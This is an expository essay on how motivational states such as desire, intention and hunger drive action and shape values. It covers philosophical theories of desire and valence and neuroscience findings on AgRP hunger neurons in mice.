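# How mental states that drive action and planning shape what humans value

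## What does it mean for a mental state to drive action?

Motivation is the part of mental life that gets people and animals to do things. Psychologists study it mostly through hunger, thirst, learning and habit, while philosophers study it through the concepts of desire, intention and reasons for action. Both groups are also interested in value, since what people come to care about is presumably connected to the states that move them to act. Researchers still disagree about this connection, including which mental states drive action.

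An action-driving state changes what an agent sets out to do, not only how the agent does it. For example, a woman walking to the library sees scaffolding across the pavement and crosses the road. Seeing the scaffolding changes her route but not her errand. If she then becomes very hungry, she may well put off the library to find a sandwich, and in that case her hunger is an action-driving state.

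The contrast between obstacles and hunger comes from a 2023 online essay by Michele Campolo, a researcher interested in artificial agents that could reason about ethics. The essay makes three claims about humans. The first is that human mental content can be abstract. Mental content is whatever a mental state is about or represents, such as food, an obstacle or a future event. Campolo writes that other animals probably grasp that a pond and a river will both quench thirst, but their thinking stays closer to what they perceive, whereas people recombine what they have perceived until they arrive at mathematics, religion and ethics. The second claim is that some mental content drives behaviour, sometimes without awareness. For example, a person can reach for a glass of water before noticing that they are thirsty. The third claim is that part of what drives behaviour changes with experience and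 reflection.

The third claim rests on a division of action-driving states into two categories. The first is innate drives, which are motivational states that arise from bodily needs. These are largely fixed. Barring a drastic change to body or mind, a person will get hungry and act on it nearly every day of her life. The second is judgements about what is valuable, worth doing or better than the alternatives, which people can and do revise. Campolo's examples are a philosopher who changes her ethical views and acts on the new ones, a believer who loses his faith and stops valuing prayer, and a shopper who works out what is worth buying, writes a list and goes to buy it.

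This account is a few pages of informal argument on a forum, and it has not been tested. Its claims need checking one by one, because some could be true and others false. People might have abstract thoughts about value that never move them, or revise their judgements and carry on exactly as before. Campolo offered the division into two categories only as a rough one, and it leaves out a good deal of everyday wanting. Someone who wants a cup of tea has no inborn need for tea in particular, and may not have judged that tea is worthwhile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) has the similar case of Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets to win for its own sake. Nothing innate in Ben's mind explains that desire.

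The line between "what" and "how" can be hard to draw. If the woman finds the library locked and goes home, seeing the locked door has changed what she does next, even though the door is surely only an obstacle. Desires are usually divided into intrinsic ones, for things wanted at least partly for their own sake, and instrumental ones, for things wanted as means. This distinction settles most such cases. The locked door ends her instrumental desire to get into the library, but her reason for wanting the book remains. Hunger, by contrast, gave her a new end that the errand did not serve. Harder cases remain, such as the smell of bread that makes a passer-by want some. The smell could have created a desire, or it could have activated what philosophers call a standing desire, one that a person has even while it plays no part in her thoughts.

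### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Most philosophical accounts explain an action by a belief and a desire together. For example, a woman walks to the corner because she wants a sandwich and believes that the café there sells them. A belief represents how things are, while a desire, in the broadest usage, disposes the agent to bring something about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account of this type as defining desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action rather than by any particular feeling.

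A belief and a desire can have the same content. A person can believe that there will be soup for lunch and also want there to be soup for lunch. So Campolo's phrase "mental content that drives behaviour" is a little loose. The state that has the content drives behaviour, unless the content is itself directive, meaning that it specifies what to do, as some philosophers hold about hunger.

The standard way to distinguish beliefs from desires goes back to a story in *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may turn out identical. But suppose the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to fix it by changing the list to "margarine". If the detective has written "butter", the mistake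 is in the record, and he should correct it. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) puts it in current terms, the lists differ in direction of fit. A belief, like the detective's record, has to match the world, while the world has to change to match a desire, as it does with the shopper's list.

The difference between beliefs and desires is easier to picture than to state. The philosopher John Searle described it in terms of responsibility. On his account, a false belief is itself at fault, whereas the world is at fault, so to speak, when a desire goes unfulfilled. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, objects that nobody has explained what sort of responsibility this is. There is no moral sense, for instance, in which the world ought to fit someone's desire to commit a murder out of curiosity.

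Michael Smith tried to distinguish belief from desire without the "ought". On his account, when a person perceives that something is not so, a belief that it is so tends to disappear, while a desire for it tends to survive and to dispose the person to bring it about. Frost gives counterexamples to both claims. My desire that the car be red *now* may well lapse when I see that it is blue, since I can see that I cannot have what I want. After years of trust, my belief in a friend's innocence may survive every appearance of guilt.

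Frost concludes that no theory of direction of fit works, and adds that Anscombe never held one. She wrote about intentions and orders, not desires, and she contrasted the detective's mistaken record with a mistaken performance, which is an event rather than a state of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is less critical, but it also finds little sign of a consensus on what the metaphor literally means.

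Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, raises a different doubt. He wants theories of action to be consistent with the findings of psychology and neuroscience. According to his *Pleasure and Desire* (2025), a desire represents an outcome as good to some degree, and that representation can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. On this view, only the intentions that result from decisions and the automatic urges to move that accompany desires have the shopping list's direction of fit. Such an urge leads to action unless something inhibits it.

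Anscombe's story seems to me free of these troubles when applied to intentions and plans, which is what she used it for. It is much less secure as a definition of desire, and it is not enough by itself to determine which states drive action.

### What makes something a desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of desire using the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically put the kettle on, enjoy the thought of tea and dislike being without it. She will also keep thinking about tea, and it will seem like a good idea to her. The theories disagree over which of these facts make it true that she wants tea and which merely tend to accompany that desire.

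The most widely held theory of desire defines it as a disposition to act. Nora wants tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to get her some. She can have this disposition without acting on it, since she may be asleep or want something else more. The condition about belief is there to exclude tics, because a woman who is disposed to stutter does not necessarily want to. But the theory still seems to count some states as desires that are not. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. He has the disposition and the belief, but he does not want to double-fault. Some defenders answer that a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, which is not the function of an anxious belief.

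According to pleasure-based theories, for Nora to want tea is for her to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to her that she has tea, and displeasure when it seems to her that she doesn't. Galen Strawson supports this view by imagining creatures that can feel but were never able to act. He thinks they would still want the things that pleased them. Critics reply that pleasure seems to be an effect of getting what one wants, and an effect cannot be the same thing as its cause.

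Others hold that to want tea is to believe that tea is good. Stampe and Graham Oddie separately developed a version in which to want tea is for tea to *appear* good. Something can appear good to a person who does not believe it is, just as a passer-by can look like someone famous to a person who knows he is not. Animals are a problem for both versions, because a rat wants to get away from a cat, but it is doubtful that rats represent anything as good.

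T. M. Scanlon explains desire in terms of attention. Nora has a desire for tea, in his sense, if the thought of tea keeps occurring to her in a favourable light and directs her attention towards apparent reasons for having some. This account may describe too narrow a kind of attention. A football fan who wants her team to win also notices scores, newspapers and conversations about the match, most of which are not reasons to want the team to win.

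The last single-feature theory comes from neuroscience. In learning theory, reward is the signal that makes the behaviour before it more or less likely to recur. According to Timothy Schroeder, Nora's desire for tea is her mind's use of representations of tea to drive this kind of learning. He and Carolyn Morillo agree that a single brain system, which releases the chemical dopamine, causes much of what people associate with desire. Morillo thinks the system's activity is pleasure itself, while Schroeder thinks it is a learning signal that normally causes pleasure. The evidence for Schroeder's view includes the finding that rats could still enjoy tastes after losing the system. But his theory has the strange consequence that something unable to move or feel might have desires, provided it could represent things and learn in the right way.

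According to holistic theories, a state is a desire if it has enough of these features. No single feature defines desire, and the threshold for "enough" is vague.

On every theory, Nora wants tea, because she has all of the features. The theories differ about a woman who wishes never to have been born. No action could bring that about, and she knows it. On the action-based theory, she seems to have no such desire. Its defenders can accept this and call her attitude a mere wish, or they can insist that she has some disposition to act, but not one that reasonable people are likely to act on. On the pleasure-based theory, her wish is a desire, since the thought of her own birth pains her and the thought of never having been born would be a relief. The wish also counts as a desire on other theories if never having existed appears good to her, or if her mind keeps returning to the reasons for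 it. On Schroeder's theory, whether it counts depends on how her brain learns, which she could not find out by asking herself what she wants.

The disagreement affects how much there is to discover about motivation. If a disposition to act is what makes a state a desire, then desires drive action by definition. If pleasure or learning makes it one, a desire could exist without driving any action, and experiments can examine how wanting and doing are linked in particular creatures. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* notes that philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any motivating state. This makes "every action comes from a desire" close to trivial, and it doesn't help settle whether a belief about what is good can move someone on its own. Defining desire broadly, as any disposition to bring something about, excludes the wish never to have been born, but that matters little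 when the subject is what moves people to act.

### Feeling, intending and valuing

Several of these theories include valence, the goodness or badness that a feeling, thought or prospect has for the person who has it. Valence differs from reward in the learning theorist's sense, since a reward signal could change later behaviour without feeling like anything. Carruthers makes valence central to decision-making. On his account, when a person imagines doing something, brain networks that evaluate outcomes respond to the imagined result with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of how she represents the future event, making it seem pleasant or unpleasant. Her desire is this representation, and it feeds into an estimate of how much each option is worth.

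In *The affective gradient hypothesis*, the psychologist Amitai Shenhav similarly proposes that affect, or feeling, is the only form of value that drives action. In the dominant models, by contrast, estimates of value direct action, and feelings shape those estimates or follow from them. Shenhav's hypothesis has not been established, but if it is correct, the judgements in Campolo's second category would have to engage feeling before they could move anyone to act.

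A decision produces an intention, a commitment to a course of action that persists and guides further planning. In ordinary speech, a person "wants" to go to the dentist on Tuesday and "wants" a slice of cake, but *Explaining our Actions* (2025), Carruthers's book, treats this as a confusion of two very different states. She is attracted to the cake, but she may intend to go to the dentist, and plan her Tuesday around it, without finding the appointment at all attractive.

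Plenty of behaviour involves no decision. In *Which actions?*, Carruthers lists habits, the fine movements of skilled performance, and acts that emotion causes directly, such as turning to run from a sudden threat. A professional tennis player can begin to return a serve before consciously seeing where the ball is going, and afterwards sincerely report having decided to hit it down the line. So a mental state can drive action in a weaker sense than the one in Campolo's contrast, because it can set off a movement without giving the agent an end to plan for. Observers easily mistake such movements for the pursuit of an end, because they can nearly always find a sensible purpose to explain them afterwards.

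Valuing something means treating it as worth pursuing or protecting, which can differ from merely wanting it. Suppose a drunken reveller wakes a woman at night. She wants to yell at him, but she also wants not to act on that desire. Harry Frankfurt called desires about one's own desires second-order, but such a desire need not express a value. She may want to hold back only so that he doesn't throw rocks at her window. David Lewis, who explained valuing through second-order desires, therefore required them to be intrinsic, or held for their own sake. If she wants to be civil for its own sake, and sees keeping quiet as one way of being civil, it is more natural to say that she values civility, even if she ends up yelling.

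## Is hunger a report, a command or an evaluation?

The woman who put off the library to find a sandwich was hungry before she wanted that sandwich, and philosophers disagree about what her hunger represented. If it represented that her body was short of energy, it was a report, like the detective's record of what the shopper bought. If it represented that she should eat, it was a command, like the shopping list. If it represented food as good for her just then, it was an evaluation.

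The three answers differ on when hunger goes wrong. Suppose someone ate a large breakfast and gets hungry at one o'clock only because she always has lunch then. If hunger is a report of an energy shortage, hers is false. If it is a command to eat, it can't be true or false, although she might have good reason to ignore it. An evaluation would be inaccurate if eating again would do her no good.

If hunger is a report of low energy, we also have to explain why it leads us to eat. A driver who sees that his tank is nearly empty will stop for petrol only if he wants to keep driving, and a report of low energy would presumably lead us to eat only if we had a relevant desire too. A command or an evaluation seems more closely tied to action, so it would leave less to explain.

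Scientists often describe hunger in terms that suggest it is a report. Beaulieu and Blundell (2020), in *The Psychobiology of Hunger*, call it a conscious sensation, distinct from pain or fear, and a marker of underlying biological processes, though they say a person's surroundings also influence it. But a marker need not represent anything, just as a rash can be a marker of measles without being about measles.

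### Describing and directing at once

Hunger might be both a report and a command. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), the philosopher Ruth Millikan argued that some signals and mental states have both directions of fit, meaning they describe how things are and also direct what to do. She named them after the pushmi-pullyu, a Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end.

Her account uses an idea of function borrowed from biology. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its type did that explains why the type has survived. A thing can have a function that it rarely performs. The blink reflex exists because it sometimes keeps dirt out of the eye, even if most blinks are useless. On this account, a representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it to make its content true. It is descriptive if its content must already be true for the user to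 do its job in the normal way. For example, a man's belief that there is an umbrella in the cupboard will help him stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

One of her simplest examples is the call a hen makes when she finds food. The call brings the chicks to the food, and it has survived because chicks that came got fed, so it is directive, with content something like "come here and eat". Coming is useful only when the hen has found food, so the call is also descriptive, with the content "there is food here".

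A hen calls from where the food is, and her chick runs toward the call. A direct link between hearing the call and running toward it is enough to get the chick fed. Millikan thinks it reasonable to assume that the chick does not form a belief that there is food by the hen, call up its desire to eat, or work out that going to the hen would satisfy that desire.

Millikan also argues that these two-sided representations are more primitive than beliefs and desires. A goal and information about how to reach it, such as where food is, are useful to an animal only together. An animal that stored its facts and goals separately would already need a way to combine them, whereas the chick doesn't.

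Hunger partly resembles the hen's call. It varies with the state of the body, it leads to eating, and eating mostly helps when the body needs food or soon will. A hungry animal need not reason from "I am short of energy" to "I should eat". But the call also guides the chick to the right place, whereas the woman had to combine her hunger with a belief about the café. So if hunger is a pushmi-pullyu state, it replaces only part of her reasoning.

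In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Marc Artiga objects that Millikan's theory makes every representation both descriptive and directive, including the beliefs and desires she wanted to keep separate. In theories like hers, a representation always stands between something that produces it and something that uses it. For instance, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers hear the slap and hide. Hiding benefits them only when there is danger, so the slap describes danger. The slap also has the function of getting them to hide, so it directs them to hide. Artiga points out that the same reasoning applies to any representation, because some condition must hold for its user to succeed and the representation must have some effect on the user. All representations therefore necessarily describe and direct. This would undermine one attraction of the theory, which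 was the prospect of explaining how pure commands and pure descriptions developed from something simpler.

An obvious defence is that a belief, unlike a tail-slap, has no particular effect on behaviour. The man can use his belief about the umbrella to stay dry, or to work out whether a friend has returned it. Artiga replies by supposing that, on hearing the slap, some beavers hide, some run, some guard the burrow, and some stop to think. Millikan's theory can still explain why the slap means danger, because danger made all of these responses useful. But to give that explanation she has to pick out a definite set of responses, and that set could then serve as the content of a command. He grants that such a command may be much less definite than "hide!". However, "hide, run, guard the burrow or think" may not be a command at all.

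Millikan has replied that Artiga misunderstood her position and left out parts of it that are incompatible with his conclusion. Her 1995 definition of directive content seems narrower than the one he uses. It requires a representation to have the function of bringing about its own content, so having an effect is not enough. The umbrella belief affects what the man does, but its function is not to get an umbrella into the cupboard. This reply is good but incomplete, because Artiga could still say that the belief has a second content, made up of its effects, and Millikan would need a principled way to exclude that.

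The philosopher Bauer defends Millikan's pushmi-pullyu idea by separating it from her theory of content. He takes the idea to be an explanation of how simple organisms adjust their behaviour to their surroundings without inference. If it conflicts with a theory of what gives states their content, he thinks the theory is at fault. But he doubts that the idea has much use beyond simple organisms, and he considers pushmi-pullyu states borderline representations at best. Human hunger would then be a poor candidate for a pushmi-pullyu state, because people can use it in reasoning.

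Nicholas Shea, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguishes descriptive from directive content by what explains a state's place in the system that contains it. As Carruthers (2023) summarises the theory in *On Valence*, a state descriptively represents a condition if its role became stable because it carries information about that condition. It has directive content if its role became stable because it brings about an outcome. Hunger seems to have both kinds of content, since it would be of little use if it had no connection with the body's needs, and of no use if it never led to eating. Shea's distinction therefore clarifies the question without forcing a choice between report and command.

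### When does a cause become a command?

Many things cause behaviour without representing it. The heart's contractions reliably move oxygen around the body, but it would be odd to say that the heart commands the blood to deliver oxygen. Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such a state a trigger and asks what else a state needs to count as representing what is to be done.

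Her answer has two conditions. First, the state must make a specific contribution to an outcome, which means roughly that small changes in the state make small changes in the outcome. The brain activity that keeps a person balanced while she throws a ball doesn't represent throwing, because nearly everything else she does depends on balance too. Second, the state must be able to bring about the outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner can go to the shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. The content of his intention explains why he gets the ingredient in such different circumstances, which a list of his movements would not. He doesn't have to actually vary his behaviour, as long as he would if the shop were shut.

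In Ward's view, a directive state is tightly connected to an outcome and loosely connected to the movements that produce it. This may seem to reverse the common view that a state is more directive the more tightly it is tied to behaviour. Ward answers that defenders of the common view assume the state is a representation and then ask what type of content it has. A tight connection is not enough to make something a representation, because hearts would then count as directive representations.

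The blink reflex fails her test. When something comes at the eye, the reflex closes the lids to protect it. If a doctor holds the lids open, the reflex has no other way to protect the eye. The person may put up a hand or turn away, but those are different responses. The reflex is a trigger, like the firing of a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract.

Ward includes biological drives among the states whose status is unclear, but hunger seems to do well on her test. The woman could buy a sandwich, go home and cook, or ask a friend for a biscuit, and if the café were shut she would try somewhere else. Hunger's contribution to behaviour also looks specific, since a hungrier person will typically eat more, whereas a thirstier one will drink more. Eating is the outcome that hunger can reach in so many ways. If the outcome were restoring energy, and eating counted as a single behaviour, hunger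 could achieve it in only one way, just as the heart can circulate oxygen in only one way. To that extent, the test supports "eat" over "restore your energy" as the content of hunger.

That result depends on how one counts behaviours, a difficulty Ward acknowledges. If beating at 80 beats a minute and beating at 90 are two behaviours, then the heart has several ways of moving blood. She suggests that the purpose of the explanation might determine what counts as one behaviour, or that two behaviours are different only if the system using the representation treats them as different. She does not claim that either suggestion is complete.

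Low blood sugar also leads people to eat by whatever means are available, and it does so by making them hungry. It seems to meet both of Ward's conditions, yet few would call it a representation. Perhaps it matters which state is responsible for the flexibility. Patrick Butlin argues that hunger is not a desire, because it affects action only indirectly, by changing what an animal finds rewarding. If he is right, the desires that hunger strengthens may be responsible for the flexible pursuit of food, and the case for calling hunger a command is weaker than the test suggests.

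### "Less of this" or "this is bad"

Hunger also usually has valence. It feels unpleasant, and it makes food seem good. Philosophers have two general theories of valence, which differ on whether valence is itself a kind of command.

Imperativists, chiefly Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward, hold that every unpleasant experience contains the instruction "less of me!", where "me" is the whole experience, including the instruction. A pleasant experience contains "more of me!". Carruthers defends a rival theory, evaluativism, in which valence represents how good or bad something is. This representation comes in degrees and doesn't require a concept of goodness. He compares it to seeing that one crowd is larger than another without counting. With hunger, the processes that evaluate food respond to the state of the body as well as to the food, so the same slice of bread can seem better before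 lunch than after it.

According to imperativism about valence, the unpleasantness of hunger is a command, "Less of me!" This differs from the view that hunger commands eating, because the command doesn't mention food. On Carruthers's account, the automatic urges that accompany desires and emotions arise separately from the unpleasantness, so a hungry person could have an urge to eat whichever theory of valence is correct.

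Carruthers's main argument is that the instruction is unnecessary. Valence responds to things that have been good or bad for survival and reproduction, and to things that predict them. This is why it is useful for learning and making decisions, so by Shea's standard it represents value. Imperativists must then say that valence is a pushmi-pullyu state, which both represents value and gives an instruction, and explain what the instruction adds. Suppose a woman bites into an apple and enjoys it more than she expected. Her brain raises the value it has stored for apples, and she expects to enjoy the next one more. An imperativist can describe the same process as an increase in the expected strength of the instruction "more of me!". Carruthers accepts that this description is consistent with the science of learning, but he does not think the instruction helps to explain anything.

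Carruthers also argues that imperativism makes false predictions. People often find themselves staring at a gruesome accident, even though the command "less of me!" should make them look away. An evaluativist can say that bad things attract attention because they are important to know about. He also expects instructions to be in or near the brain networks that control movement or maintain goals, but valence signals are mostly elsewhere.

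The imperativists' best argument is that someone could apparently register that a thing is bad without being moved to act, whereas the command "less of me!" already motivates action. Carruthers replies that valence need not motivate anyone directly. It can affect action through decisions, and it can strengthen existing urges by drawing attention to the thing evaluated. Imperativists also point to moods that don't seem to be about anything. If a person is depressed for no reason, it is hard to say what her mood represents as bad. Carruthers answers that her mood is about the world in general, so a blue sky or her favourite music gives her no pleasure.

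Carruthers's predictions about attention and the brain seem less damaging to the command theory than he suggests. A person who stares at an accident may feel an urge to look away but a stronger curiosity, and people do sometimes watch such things through their fingers. "Do something to get less of this" could be an instruction to the processes that choose between actions, and it would then not need to be in a region that controls movement. But such an instruction has to compete with others by its strength, as estimates of value do, which makes the command and evaluation theories hard to tell apart by looking at what people choose. Carruthers's remaining complaint, that the instruction is superfluous, is persuasive if one accepts his way of assigning content.

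### Why a hungry person wants food and not a pill

Suppose the hungry woman could take a pill that removed every unpleasant feeling of hunger but gave her no nourishment. If she were moved only by an instruction to have less of the experience, she should be as happy with the pill as with the sandwich. Carruthers raises a broader version of this worry, which is that if valence is the basis of every decision and is always an instruction about one's own experience, then people do everything for the sake of their experiences.

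T. M. Scanlon describes thirst as a dry mouth together with the thought that a drink would relieve the dryness and feel good. On his account, the thirsty person takes this future pleasure as a reason to drink. *The mind of the hungry agent* (2020), a paper on how the feeling of hunger motivates people, objects that an account like this makes eating too similar to taking a tablet for a headache. A person with a headache doesn't care about swallowing the tablet itself and would take any equally good relief. People occasionally treat hunger this way. For example, someone busy might notice that she is light-headed and irritable and would gladly take an appetite suppressant. But hungry people don't usually eat because they have noticed symptoms of hunger. Animals also get hungry and eat, and many of them probably have no thoughts about relieving discomfort.

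*The mind of the hungry agent* proposes an alternative in which attention is central, and compares hunger with pain. In pain, bodily sensation and unpleasantness can occur separately. Some patients can feel where a painful stimulus is but don't mind it and find it easy to ignore. Another patient felt something unpleasant but could not locate it or describe it further. These cases suggest that unpleasantness keeps a person's attention engaged, while sensation determines what they attend to. Someone with a burnt hand therefore feels an urge to protect the hand, not merely to stop suffering. In hunger, the paper argues, unpleasantness similarly keeps attention on sensations that come from the body's need for food, and the person feels an urge to meet that need by eating.

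The comparison works better for pain. A pain in the hand is felt in the part that needs protecting, but an ache in the stomach doesn't indicate food, so something else has to connect the two. Appetite, which the paper describes as a felt attraction to food and eating, may be part of that connection. Hunger encourages appetite, which directs attention to what there might be to eat, so a hungry person feels both an urge to eat and an attraction to food. After a dull meal that she had been looking forward to, a woman may be full but disappointed, because the meal satisfied her hunger but not her appetite. Appetite explains why a pill would disappoint her too, but it doesn't explain why someone with no appetite for anything in particular still has an urge to eat.

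Mohan Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, thinks that hunger is simply a desire to eat, produced by the bodily system that regulates energy. He calls this desire "underived", meaning that the person did not reach it by reasoning from another desire, and "pure", meaning that no sensation is part of it. Stomach pangs often accompany strong hunger, but people also get mildly hungry at their usual mealtimes without feeling anything in the stomach. People recognise a pang as a hunger pang, he argues, because they already associate it with wanting to eat.

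Much of Matthen's case rests on what he calls motivational immediacy, the idea that hunger gives a person a reason to eat without any further desire or belief about what eating will achieve. His dog eats what is in the bowl without knowing that food will restore its energy or make it less hungry. Other reasons can still outweigh hunger, as when a professor who wants lunch decides to wait because she is due at a student's oral examination. Matthen uses immediacy to argue against the view that hunger is a sensation of need, because such a sensation would move someone only if she also wanted to meet the need. He also uses it against Colin Klein, who holds that hunger is a command from the body. On Klein's account, a command gives a person a reason only if she accepts the authority of whoever issues it. Matthen sees no such extra step between being hungry and having a reason to eat.

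The argument is stronger against a pure report than against a pushmi-pullyu state. The chick also responds immediately to the hen's call, even though the call describes something. Matthen's other argument against reports is that hunger often comes before any shortage, in time to prevent one. A defender of Millikan could answer that hunger may have the function of indicating need even if it is often wrong, or that it describes an occasion for eating rather than a shortage. So hunger may well carry information, but information about need would not by itself explain why the woman wants to eat.

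Matthen imagines an animal that is always hungry and eats as constantly as it breathes. Its hunger makes it eat, even though eating never reduces that hunger. He also describes a person with an eating disorder who knows that no amount of food will end her hunger, but whose hunger still moves her to eat. If these cases are possible, wanting to eat is different from wanting to stop being hungry, even though a meal usually satisfies both desires.

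A pill that ended the woman's hunger would take away her desire to eat without satisfying it. In the same way, a man who misses his daughter could perhaps take a drug that stopped him wanting to see her, but he would still not have seen her. Imperativism may be right about why hunger feels bad. But hunger cannot consist only of an instruction to have less of the feeling, so an imperativist has to add an urge or desire to eat.

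## How does hunger change what an animal does?

In 1943 the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed that behaviour starts with bodily needs. In his theory, going without food puts an animal in an unpleasant state, which he called a drive, that makes it more active in general. Eventually something it does leads to food. Eating reduces the drive, which reinforces whatever the animal did just before, so it will probably do the same thing the next time it is hungry. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots*, which draws on Hull, gives the example of closing the windows when one is cold.

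The theory uses one mechanism to explain both why hungry animals act and how they learn what to do. It also implies that food matters to an animal only because it ends hunger.

### What drive reduction could not explain

In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats learned which way to turn in a maze to get a drink of saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. The drink left the rats as short of energy as before, so the result is evidence against the idea that food reinforces behaviour only by meeting a need.

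Sham feeding raises a similar problem. A tube in the animal's stomach or throat drains whatever it swallows before digestion. The animal still eats eagerly, and usually eats much more than a normal meal. The opposite experiment is to nourish an animal without letting it eat. According to *Addiction and will*, an essay on drives in addiction, animals that got all the calories they needed through the stomach still went after food.

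A defender of Hull could say that tasting and swallowing reduce the drive for a while, whether or not any energy reaches the body. That may be true, but the drive is then no longer the same thing as the need, and unless it can be measured separately, the theory can fit almost any result. *Addiction and will* defends drive reduction with a different argument, based on Freud. It argues that the word "reward" conflates seeking something with being gratified by it, so an animal with a full stomach may still have an urge to seek. The paper thus keeps the idea of a drive but concedes that meeting the need does not end the drive.

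*Humans have a basic physical and psychological need to move the body*, a paper that treats physical activity as a drive, says psychologists sidelined Hull's theory mainly because consuming what one needs does not always reduce the drive for it. It adds that people pursue pleasure for its own sake and sometimes seek out pain.

### Wanting and liking

Incentive theories, which replaced Hull's, hold that a need changes how attractive things are. Food tastes better to a hungry person, and a cool breeze is more pleasant to someone who is hot. Physiologists call this effect alliesthesia. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge traces how this idea was extended to cues. Dalbir Bindra proposed in the 1970s that a cue for a reward takes on some of the reward's power to attract. Frederick Toates added in the 1980s that the cue's power depends on the animal's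 state when it meets the cue. The smell of bread could therefore make a hungry passer-by want some but leave a well-fed one almost indifferent.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) quotes the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's short statement of incentive theory, which says that a hungry animal eats because it finds food rewarding and a sated animal stops because it finds food aversive. On this view, rats work for saccharin because they find sweetness attractive, and sham-fed animals keep eating because the food never fills them up and so stays attractive. Feeding through the stomach is harder for the theory to explain, because an incentive theorist would expect it to make food less attractive but not necessarily to remove the attraction.

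Attraction and pleasure usually go together, but Berridge argues that they are separate processes. He calls the attraction "wanting", or incentive salience. A cue with incentive salience is hard to ignore, and an animal will approach it and sometimes try to eat it, even if it is a metal lever. Unlike much ordinary wanting, "wanting" in this sense doesn't require a belief or plan. "Liking" is the pleasure reaction to the reward itself. Researchers measure it in rats by filming them in close-up. After tasting sugar, a rat sticks out its tongue and licks its paws, while a disgusting taste makes it gape and shake its head. These reactions do not prove that the rat feels anything, and Berridge usually keeps both words in quotation marks.

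Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed earlier research and tested how much capacity for reward rats keep after losing their dopamine. They concluded that dopamine produces "wanting", and that neither pleasure nor learning about rewards depends on it. Their conclusion, if correct, counts against both Morillo's view that dopamine activity is pleasure and Schroeder's view that it is a learning signal.

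### Switching hunger on in a fed mouse

Neuroscientists can produce something like hunger in a mouse that has just eaten by activating its AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Hormones that signal an energy shortage normally activate these cells. Researchers can also breed mice whose AgRP neurons contain a light-sensitive protein, then switch the cells on with light from an optical fibre. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) found that activating only 800 of these cells made mice eat voraciously within minutes.

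In 2015 several groups recorded AgRP neurons in awake mice and found that the cells go quiet almost as soon as food appears. Researchers had long assumed that the cells stay active throughout a meal, until hormones signal that the body has enough energy, which would fit Hull's theory well. Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, used miniature microscopes on the heads of four hungry mice to watch calcium levels in the cells, which rise when a neuron fires. When the mice received a pellet of chow, activity fell rapidly in 106 of 110 neurons, starting before the first bite. A pellet that the mice could see but not reach had nearly the same effect, and after training so did a brief light and sound that predicted liquid food.

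A fake pellet, such as a block of wood, also lowered activity, but activity recovered soon after the mouse touched the block. When the experimenters took real food away early in the meal, activity gradually rose again. So the cells respond to the expectation of food, but their activity stays low only if the mouse eats. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports that the cells' electrical firing also dropped while hungry mice fed.

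These findings might support Hull's theory in part, because AgRP activity offers a way to measure a drive separately from the need, and food does reduce that activity. But the sight of food silences AgRP neurons before the mouse eats. If these neurons make a mouse eat, it is unclear why the mouse goes on to eat the food.

In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) found that the effect of these neurons outlasts their activity. They used light to stimulate the neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then turned the light off and provided food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast. Even one minute of stimulation raised the amount they ate over the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and a half-hour wait between the light and the food only modestly reduced the effect. The mice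 also worked for food after the light was off, making on average 223 presses on a lever that delivered pellets and 28 on a lever that did nothing.

Thirst seems to work differently. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst-promoting neurons in four mice, the mice drank heavily while the light was on, but an hour of stimulation had no effect on later drinking. Hunger may therefore be a poor model for other drives. A later paper, *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* (Chen, Essner and colleagues, 2019), attributed the lasting effect on eating to neuropeptide Y (NPY), a chemical messenger that AgRP neurons release.

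### Unpleasant to have, rewarding to satisfy

Betley and colleagues also tested whether AgRP activity is unpleasant, as Hull's theory would require. They gave fed mice two flavours of gel with no nutritional value, and switched the neurons on while the mice ate one of them. The eight mice with light-sensitive neurons came to like that flavour less, compared with six control mice. Hungry mice came to like a flavour more when the neurons were silenced as they ate it.

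Twenty hungry mice came to spend more time on the side of a box where experimenters had silenced their AgRP neurons. Fed mice didn't, presumably because they had little hunger to escape. In another test, entering one side of the box switched the neurons on, and twelve mice learned to avoid that side over seven sessions.

The unpleasantness was mild, however. The mice did not learn to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole to turn the stimulation off. Stimulation did not make them avoid a new taste the way a nausea-inducing drug does, and it did not counteract their preference for a place where they had received cocaine.

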